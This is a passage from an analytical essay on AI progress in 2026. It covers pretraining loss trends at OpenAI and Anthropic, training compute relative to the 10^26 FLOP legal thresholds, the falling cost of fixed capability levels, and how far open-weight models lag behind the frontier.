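where E is again the loss that no model can remove, C is training compute, and k and γ are constants. If a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the part above E shrinks by the same proportion every year. Suppose that E is 0.5, the current loss is 0.90, and each year's extra compute removes a fifth of the difference. The loss falls by 0.080 in the first year, 0.064 in the second and 0.051 in the third. A faster fall requires effective compute to grow faster than before.

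How much faster depends on E, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a loss close to o3's 0.902, so OpenAI went from about that level to 0.761 in eleven months. The increase in effective compute needed for this is

((0.902 − E) / (0.761 − E))^(1/γ)

If γ is 0.15, close to the value implied by DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the increase is 3-fold if E is zero, 18-fold if E is 0.5 and 66-fold if E is 0.6. In an ordinary year, a fourfold increase in compute and a threefold gain from better methods would combine to give a 12-fold increase. OpenAI's progress in 2026 could therefore have been fairly ordinary or quite extraordinary. The sevenfold acceleration looks dramatic partly because OpenAI's earlier progress in pretraining was so slow.

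OpenAI did not say how much compute each model used, so its chart does not show whether losses fell because of more compute or because of better methods or data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart but wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would help to separate the causes, since the 2026 models would lie on the same line as the older ones if OpenAI had only used more compute, and below it if the company had found better methods or data.

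### Whether the bend is real

Toby Ord, who had argued in 2025 that RL scales poorly, worries that the bend is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI measured its losses on code, and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. A company that doubled the share of code in its training text would get a lower loss on this test even if its models were no better at anything else.

OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out data. This is probably a smaller problem, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them all similarly.

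Mowshowitz mentions a third possible distortion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokeniser, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary. A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer and longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokeniser needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's loss would be about 0.96 per new token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a clear improvement, hidden by the change of tokeniser. Correcting for this would make the early part of the curve steeper and the bend less sharp. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

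We can partly test Ord's objection about code with open-weight models, because anyone can measure their loss on any text. Ivanov did this for the research group Aether in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), which covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured the losses of their base models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in tokenisers.

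The three kinds of loss were strongly correlated, and Ivanov's main results were nearly the same whichever kind he used. So loss on code is a reasonable substitute for loss in general, at least among open-weight models. OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more sharply than the developers of those models did, so the test doesn't fully answer Ord. Still, the test makes it less likely that the whole bend is an artefact.

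### Faster pretraining without an equal gain in capability

According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the same size as the sevenfold acceleration in pretraining. If pretraining drove capability, capability should also have accelerated greatly.

Anthropic's AECI shows the same mismatch over a longer period. OpenAI's models improved faster while their pretraining loss was almost flat than over a period in which it fell steeply. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the models gained 22 points in eleven months, or about 24 points a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, the loss fell by 0.141 and the models gained 27 points in nineteen months, or about 17 points a year.

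One explanation is that improvements in pretraining replaced gains from RL that were running out, as Ord had predicted. In that case, progress might have slowed much more without better base models. Another explanation is that lower loss takes time to become useful, because a company has to develop post-training that suits the new base model. A third is that the improvement in loss is smaller than it looks, for the reasons Ord gives. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

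The index complicates the comparison too, because nobody knows whether a point near 170 represents as much progress as a point near 130.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's series begins in March 2023, the month in which OpenAI released GPT-4.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
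| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

(The AECI scores for 2026 are not comparable with those in Anthropic's earlier documents. In June the company gave 161.3 for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, so it has evidently changed the index or the way it tests models.)

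Among Anthropic's released models, the loss curve steepened only slightly in 2026, although 机器之心 describes it as turning sharply downwards. The loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or 0.020 a year. It fell by another 0.013 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, or 0.022 a year. Including Anthropic's unreleased models, the best of which had reached 0.225 by November, raises the rate since April to about 0.043 a year. Even with those models included, Anthropic's acceleration is far smaller than OpenAI's.

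The difference is consistent with OpenAI partly catching up in 2026 after its long pause. Anthropic had kept improving its base models fairly steadily, so it had less catching up to do.

In late 2025, Anthropic's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast. nostalgebraist had suggested that large-scale RL caused this, as it had at OpenAI a year earlier. If better pretraining were the cause, one would expect Anthropic's loss to fall faster from about the same time. It fell by 0.029 in the fourteen months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, or about 0.025 a year, only slightly above the long-run average. This supports nostalgebraist's explanation, although a comparison of two points more than a year apart could easily miss a change between them.

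The updates to Fable 5 show that loss and capability are only loosely connected over short periods. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 AECI points over Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points, and its loss fell by a further 0.011. Post-training probably caused most of the first gain, and a better base model may have contributed a good deal to the second.

In Anthropic's record, Opus 5.5 is the best evidence of progress that did not come from a larger model. Anthropic's Opus models have smaller base models than its Fable models, yet Opus 5.5 had a lower loss and a higher AECI score than Fable 5.1, which came out a month earlier. Better data or methods could explain this, but so could training the smaller model on more text or distilling it from a larger one. Anthropic has not published the size or compute of any of these models.

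Vladimir Nesov, who has also estimated the sizes of Anthropic's models, believes Opus 5.5 benefited from new pretraining methods equivalent to about three times more compute. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5's base model with additional pretraining. If he is right, Opus 5.5 reached a lower loss through better methods and Fable 5.2 through more compute.

### Training runs below 10^26 FLOP

McCandlish's statement gives some of the compute information that the loss curves lack. He announced that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. These models include some that advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes RL and other post-training, according to a later clarification by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's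 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

This is much less than many outsiders had assumed. Toby Ord's estimate for GPT-4.5, from early 2025, implies about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining alone. If that is right, most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than half as much compute as GPT-4.5, a much less capable model released at least a year earlier.

"Most" allows for exceptions. Nesov, replying on backslashN's page, points out that the Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks some or all of the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 used less than that. He had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4 models, so he has reduced his estimate of their active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion. For Fable 5 he now uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as an illustration, whereas he had previously estimated 1.3 × 10^27 for the Mythos models.

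The statement also doesn't rule out a very large Mythos model. A model with 10 trillion total parameters can take less than 10^26 FLOP to train if few of them are active, so Mythos Preview could have been much larger than Opus 4.6 while its training compute stayed below McCandlish's threshold.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan concludes from the compute figures that algorithmic progress has been fast enough over the past few years to be the main cause of capability growth. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. McCandlish also attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the company's recent acceleration.

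This seems to contradict the study of 809 models, which found that compute explained most of the differences at the frontier. But that study ended in March 2025, left out reasoning models and relied on doubtful figures for the largest runs. Its conclusion could be roughly right for the period it covered but wrong for 2026.

Kaplan's claim also doesn't settle whether RL or better pretraining mattered more. Since the compute total includes post-training, "algorithmic progress" covers everything that raised capability without raising that total, including both inventing a good way to do RL and cleaning the pretraining text.

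A limit on single training runs also leaves out much of the compute a company uses. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. Nesov suspects that Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from the base model of Mythos 5. If so, training Opus 4.8 could have been cheap only because Anthropic had already paid to train a larger model. A competitor that knew only the size of the final run would underestimate the cost of repeating the work.

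Still, the figure makes the compute barrier for followers look lower. DeepSeek's pretraining run for V4 Pro was already within about a factor of ten of McCandlish's line. But a company like DeepSeek would lack Anthropic's methods, experiments and larger models to learn from.

### Google's explanation

Google DeepMind, by contrast, attributed the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment.

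An explanation based on model size predicts more compute, though Google could have used it for a larger model, more training text, more RL or more experiments. Organisational investment is harder to classify, because a company that assigns more people to a model may get better data and methods from them, which would count as algorithmic progress.

Google has not published a loss curve, although Mowshowitz and others have called on it to. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Argon had a better base model or better post-training. The accounts from Google and Anthropic may both be right, since the companies had different resources and could have improved their models in different ways.

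### Laws that use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, and place legal safety obligations on its developer. McCandlish's statement implies that a threshold based only on compute can miss some of the most capable models. He cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and he believes the incident fell outside the rules because of the threshold.

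When Anthropic backed SB 53, it supported a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, because it believes its training is more efficient.

Lowering the compute threshold tenfold may be effective only briefly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years, or in one year if the annual cut is tenfold. The pretraining of DeepSeek V4 Pro already used slightly less compute than the lower threshold. For this reason, McCandlish wants regulation to consider what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a training run.

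Proposals for international agreements have the same weakness. backslashN discusses one called Plan A, which would allow companies to publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them for dangerous models. Monitoring becomes harder as the necessary cluster gets smaller. Nesov replied that the difficulty depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a model of that level would still need 10^26 FLOP.

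### The disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan

Pachocki regards pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence and thinks developers' other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. He points out that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68. He also notes that letting a model reason at length does not lower its loss, and he takes this to mean that loss measures something basic that longer answers cannot supply.

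Kaplan writes, "Loss misses a lot about what makes models capable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*). His main evidence is that large-scale RL greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. For example, OpenAI's o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a worse loss.

He also argues that a company can make a model's loss worse without making the final model weaker, for example by changing how it reduces the learning rate at the end of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its average loss is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. Loss can therefore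 be a good indicator of capability in normal training but a poor one after changes like these.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this suggests. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining as one limitation of his proposal. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, which researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and considers it a far better measure of capability than training compute. They still disagree about how much of future progress will depend on better base models.

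Ivanov's study of open-weight models gives a rough estimate for the recent past. He fitted the equation

ECI = constant + a × loss + b × release date

Capability rose by 6.9 points a year among models whose base models have the same loss (the coefficient b, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) did not require a lower loss. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores.

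The share may be different at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have less opportunity to distil stronger models. Developers of open-weight models can distil stronger closed models during post-training, which raises capability without changing the base model's loss. The equation also treats the contributions of pretraining and post-training as separate, although RL often works better on a stronger base model. Some of the benefit of better pretraining may appear only once post-training has improved enough.

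Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. DeepSeek's RL method failed on its smallest models, which suggests that RL needs a base model of some minimum quality. But that test used weak base models and school mathematics, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much RL could improve a model with a loss of 0.76.

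The link between that loss and the mathematical results is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's post-training improved during the same period, and Pachocki identified the level only after the results appeared. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation for the range from 0.70 to 0.68 is a better test, because he published it in advance. OpenAI would get from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at its 2026 rate, or about a year and a half at its earlier rate.

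## How fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls

Work that needed last year's best model is now much cheaper, which is what we would expect if, as Kaplan believes, better methods have raised capability more than compute has. Recent estimates of the fall in price range from about fivefold to more than tenfold a year. The price of the best models, however, has hardly fallen. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

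### Price per token and cost per answer

Companies advertise a price per token, but the cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies greatly between models. A model that charges $50 per million tokens and uses 4,000 tokens per answer costs $0.20 per answer. One that charges $10 per million but uses 30,000 tokens costs $0.30, or 50% more.

Models with the same price per token can cost different amounts per task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and in September 2026 they had the same score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Astra did the tasks for about 40% of what Fable 5.1 cost. The cost also depends on how long a customer lets the model think. Astra costs $6.24 per task at its maximum effort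 setting and $1.42 at its lowest (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*).

For an AI agent, reading can cost as much as writing. An agent works in many small steps and has to read the record of its earlier steps each time. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra read about 31 tokens for every token it wrote. To avoid repeating the computation, providers store (or "cache") the intermediate results for text that the model has already read, and they charge much less for it. Apart from a charge for storing the text, the cost of a task is

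cost = new tokens read × reading price + cached tokens read × cached price + tokens written × writing price

Studies that follow only the price per token can overstate how fast answers get cheaper, because a newer model may use more tokens per answer. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the token price of reaching a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year over three years. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. But if a new model's price per token is a fiftieth of the old model's and it writes ten times as many tokens, an answer still costs a fifth as much as before.

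### From a five- to tenfold fall in price to a threefold gain in efficiency

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the price study that Steven Byrnes compared with other estimates of algorithmic progress, also counted tokens. It calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. The prices were those of each model's cheapest provider, taken from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025.

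They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. They also used practice versions of the AIME mathematics contest and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

ln(cost) = constant + a × ln(score / (1 − score)) + b × years

The coefficient b measures how cost changes with time among models with the same score. If b is −1.67, cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a cost-conscious customer would choose among those.

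The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but the researchers had only 13 data points and could not rule out that the cost had stayed the same.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They first repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Any hosting company can serve these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware.

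| Yearly fall in cost at a given score | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |

The result is an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, which includes gains from better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The researchers assumed that computing gets 30% cheaper each year, so they divided by 1/0.7, or 1.43, to remove the effect of hardware. The analysis they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean dividing by 1.3. That makes little difference, as the gain would then be about 3.5-fold a year.

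The selection of models matters more. Among all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the cost of a given score on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed or skills that these tests don't measure. That is plausible, but keeping only models that improved on price or score also makes a fall easier to find. Even with this selection, the 90% interval for the efficiency gain on the science questions is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8.

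Comparing all models with open-weight ones also gives a rough idea of how much competition lowered prices. The difference is a factor of 2.5 a year on mathematics, almost as large as the gain from better methods, but only 1.2 on the science questions.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 13 times a year

Epoch AI returned to the subject in September 2026 with a method that also measures the cost per question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score at a given date on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023, that cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53^4) remains after a year, a 13-fold fall.

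The summary article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. (The article calls the model o3, but the release date it gives, 31 January, is that of the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model of its generation, scored just as well for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, based on the unrounded figures.

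At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost of reaching the score would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months, to about 0.6 cents a question. The fall in the example was roughly 15 times larger, partly because the example begins when the score was new. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, at 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, costs fall 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly between those points, the cost of a newly reached score falls roughly 100-fold in the first 18 months, about twice the average fall.

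The remaining factor of about seven may be due to the choice of dates and models. Prices fall in steps, when someone releases a cheaper model, and this example ends with such a release. The starting cost may also be high because the first model to reach a score may need to think for a long time to do so. GPQA Diamond is also a well-known multiple-choice test, and a small model that matches an older one on it may still be worse at other work.

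Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern. The cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. A study that includes many recently reached scores will therefore find a faster average fall than one that follows older scores. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's estimate is higher than theirs. The rate also differs by subject. Epoch AI found a 16- to 19-fold fall a year for mathematics and a 7- to 10-fold fall for games.

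Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to run large losses, so part of the fall in price may come from subsidies rather than better technology. Another reader argued that the cost of finished work includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a test answer. Both objections are fair, because the 13-fold figure measures what customers pay for test answers. It may not reflect what the computing costs the seller or what a business saves.

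### GPT-6 Astra and its cheaper substitutes

OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how quickly a new ability can become cheap. On 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. It also sells a cheaper line, Sol, for everyday work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) compares the two on the version of the index then in use.

| Model | Score compared with GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
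|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 6 points lower | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol (22 September) | 5 points lower | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September) | 1 point lower | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | – | $3.26 |

In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, in which more of the test questions are private, and the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra came out at two points. Then GPT-6.2 Sol closed it. As Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports, the new model matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. That was eleven weeks after Astra's release. (Continued for a year, a fall of this speed would come to about 10,000-fold, which is why single pairs of models make poor estimates of a trend.)

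Lower prices per token could explain the whole saving. Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's prices, and its price for cached text is a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's. If both models used the same number of tokens, Sol would cost between 10% and 20% as much as GPT-6 Astra, and the measured figure is in the middle of that range. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims that both new models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

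The price cut could mean that Sol has fewer active parameters or that OpenAI earns less on each token. The equal scores also hide differences. On Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly because its answers to questions about software more often left out key facts. A customer who used Astra to answer such questions would not get the same ability for 15% of the cost.

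### Opus prices from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's Opus line has a longer history, and its price per token moved in a few large steps.

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens (read / written) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $15 / $75 |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | $15 / $75 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 / $25 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | $5 / $25 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $4 / $20 |

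Anthropic charged the same price for Opus 4.1 as for Claude 3 Opus, then cut it by two thirds with Opus 4.5, a better model released less than four months after Opus 4.1. Anthropic did not say how much of the cut came from a smaller model, more efficient serving or a thinner margin.

From Claude 3 Opus to Opus 5.5, the price per token fell 3.75-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is much slower than the estimated fall in price for a fixed level of ability, because Opus 5.5 is also a much better model. Anthropic's customers received most of the progress as a better product rather than a lower price.

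The price per token is an incomplete measure, as the latest step again shows. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, but estimates that typical work costs 40% less. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model uses fewer tokens to finish a task and that Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 60%. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the saving applies at the default effort setting, and that Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort.

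Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matches Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.1 was only weeks old and cost two and a half times as much per token. Opus 5.5 also had a lower pretraining loss, which is consistent with better methods.

### Why the best model stays expensive

The most capable model a company sells is expensive partly because it is usually large, so each token costs more to produce. As hardware and methods improve, companies can use the savings to serve a larger model, or let it think for longer, at the old price. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks had risen 3- to 18-fold a year, even though token prices were mostly falling. For example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next record score takes a hundred times as much of it, the record costs ten times more.

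A shortage of chips raises the price further, because a chip running one model can't run another at the same time. Suppose a group of chips can write a million tokens an hour with a small model or 200,000 with a large one, and customers will buy all the small model's tokens at $10 per million. The small model then brings in $10 an hour. Unless the large model sells for at least $50 per million tokens, the company makes more money by running only the small one, whatever the electricity costs.

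Cheaper chip rental can't explain the fall in token prices in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose that year while token prices plunged. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Sellers must therefore have produced more useful tokens per chip or accepted thinner margins. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the industry's costs exceed what it can charge by a growing amount.

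A company can still charge a premium for a model that nobody else can match, but not for long. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. One month later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below it on the Intelligence Index at about a third of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of the company's own GPT-6 Astra 26 days after Astra's release. In March 2026, models from four companies were within 25 points of one another in ratings based on users' votes, and Stanford HAI (2026) concluded that competition was moving towards cost and reliability.

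Once several companies can supply a given level of ability, they have to compete on price, and that level gets cheaper. To keep charging $40 or $50 per million tokens, the leader needs a better model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models that run on a home computer are a year or less behind the frontier, and similarly concludes that companies can't easily keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

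The cheaper substitute for a leading company's model often comes from the same company. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies also keep lowering the price of any given level of performance. OpenAI might lose some sales of Astra to Sol, but if it didn't sell Sol, it could lose them to a competitor.

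Some customers will pay a lot for a small improvement. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and cost about five times as much per task. If a failed task costs a business $50 in staff time, a model that fails 6 fewer times in 100 saves $3 per task on average, which is more than the price of a task with Sol. But many jobs don't need the best model. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending on it the most.

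Prices can also rise without any change in the model. Google sold Gemini 4 Argon at an introductory rate and scheduled an increase to $4 and $20 for 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

### Testing the three accounts against prices

The size account predicts that a much better model will have a higher price per token, and new top models have often fitted this prediction. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-4.5 and Mythos Preview were also far more expensive than their predecessors. But cheaper models soon had similar scores. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the token price. Unless OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol at an unusually low margin, this shows that the same level of ability did not require a very large model. A large model may still have reached that level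 first and helped to train the smaller one.

If RL caused a jump in capability, we would expect the price per token to stay the same and answers to get longer. This describes the first reasoning models well. Longer answers were an important part of their improvement and help to explain why the cost of running the best model rose until late 2025, but later gains from RL did not always need them. On the science questions, about half of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured came with higher spending per question. On mathematics and software, the scores of the best models rose only 12 to 14% faster than they would have at constant cost. They suggest that these subjects benefited most from RL, which can improve a model without making each answer more expensive. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising better models that used fewer tokens.

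If algorithmic progress is the cause, the price of a given ability should fall, and this account fits the long-run record best. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is what remains after allowing for hardware and margins. A threefold saving in training compute would produce a smaller gain than that. If a developer keeps the ratio of training text to parameters constant, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A recipe that needs a third of the training compute therefore allows a model with 1/√3, or 58%, of the parameters, which makes answers only 1.7 times cheaper. Making them three times cheaper through smaller models alone would require a ninefold cut in training compute.

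Developers can also make an existing ability cheaper by training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, distilling it from a large one, or using a mixture-of-experts design. These methods do little to create new abilities, so the price record is good evidence about catch-up progress but weak evidence about what caused a particular jump. The record also overstates how long prices can keep falling at their present speed, because sellers can cut their margins only until prices reach costs, and can go lower only while investors cover the losses.

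## Open-weight models: how long it takes to match the frontier

In 2026, the best open-weight models usually matched the overall scores of leading closed models two to six months later, though the lag was longer on some kinds of work. The lag matters commercially because a leading company can charge a premium only until someone else offers the same ability. Developers of open-weight models are the easiest followers to study, because anyone can test their models and many publish parameter counts.

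### Counting back to the first match

Raschka compares models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first commercially available closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the number of days from the closed model's release to the day the open model's weights became public.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. Anthropic had meanwhile released Fable 5.2, which scores 368. That release widened the gap in points but did not affect the lag, which is counted from the date a closed model first reached 337.

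| Open-weight model | Parameters public | Lag at release | Closed model it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

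(Raschka names the closed model only for the last two rows. The others follow from the release dates.)

These lags show no steady trend. Each is also the shortest lag that model will have, since a model falls further behind every day after its release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its parameters came out and 195 days behind when K3.1 Pro replaced it. Someone who used K3 for that whole period was on average about 145 days behind the frontier.

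The measured lag also depends on the start date. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from 23 October. Counted from that day, the lag was only 52 days. However, Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

### Four months, or six, or more

Epoch AI found a similar lag in overall capability, with the best open-weight models on average four months, or 8 points, behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from January to May 2026. In October 2025 it had found a lag of three months, or about 7 points.

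At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would take almost seven months to close, not four. Part of the difference may come from comparing models with one another instead of with a trend line. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. The first closed model to score at least that was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out 153 days before K2.6. Its score was almost two points higher than K2.6's, and a steadily rising frontier would have passed K2.6's score about seven weeks before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

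Small errors in a score can also change the lag a lot. If K2.6 had scored 149.9, it would have matched GPT-5, and the lag would have been 256 days. K2.6's margin of error runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lag for any single model is approximate.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag using METR's time horizons instead of test scores, and puts it at 4.4 months. In Mozilla's analysis, the time horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74). For example, when the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

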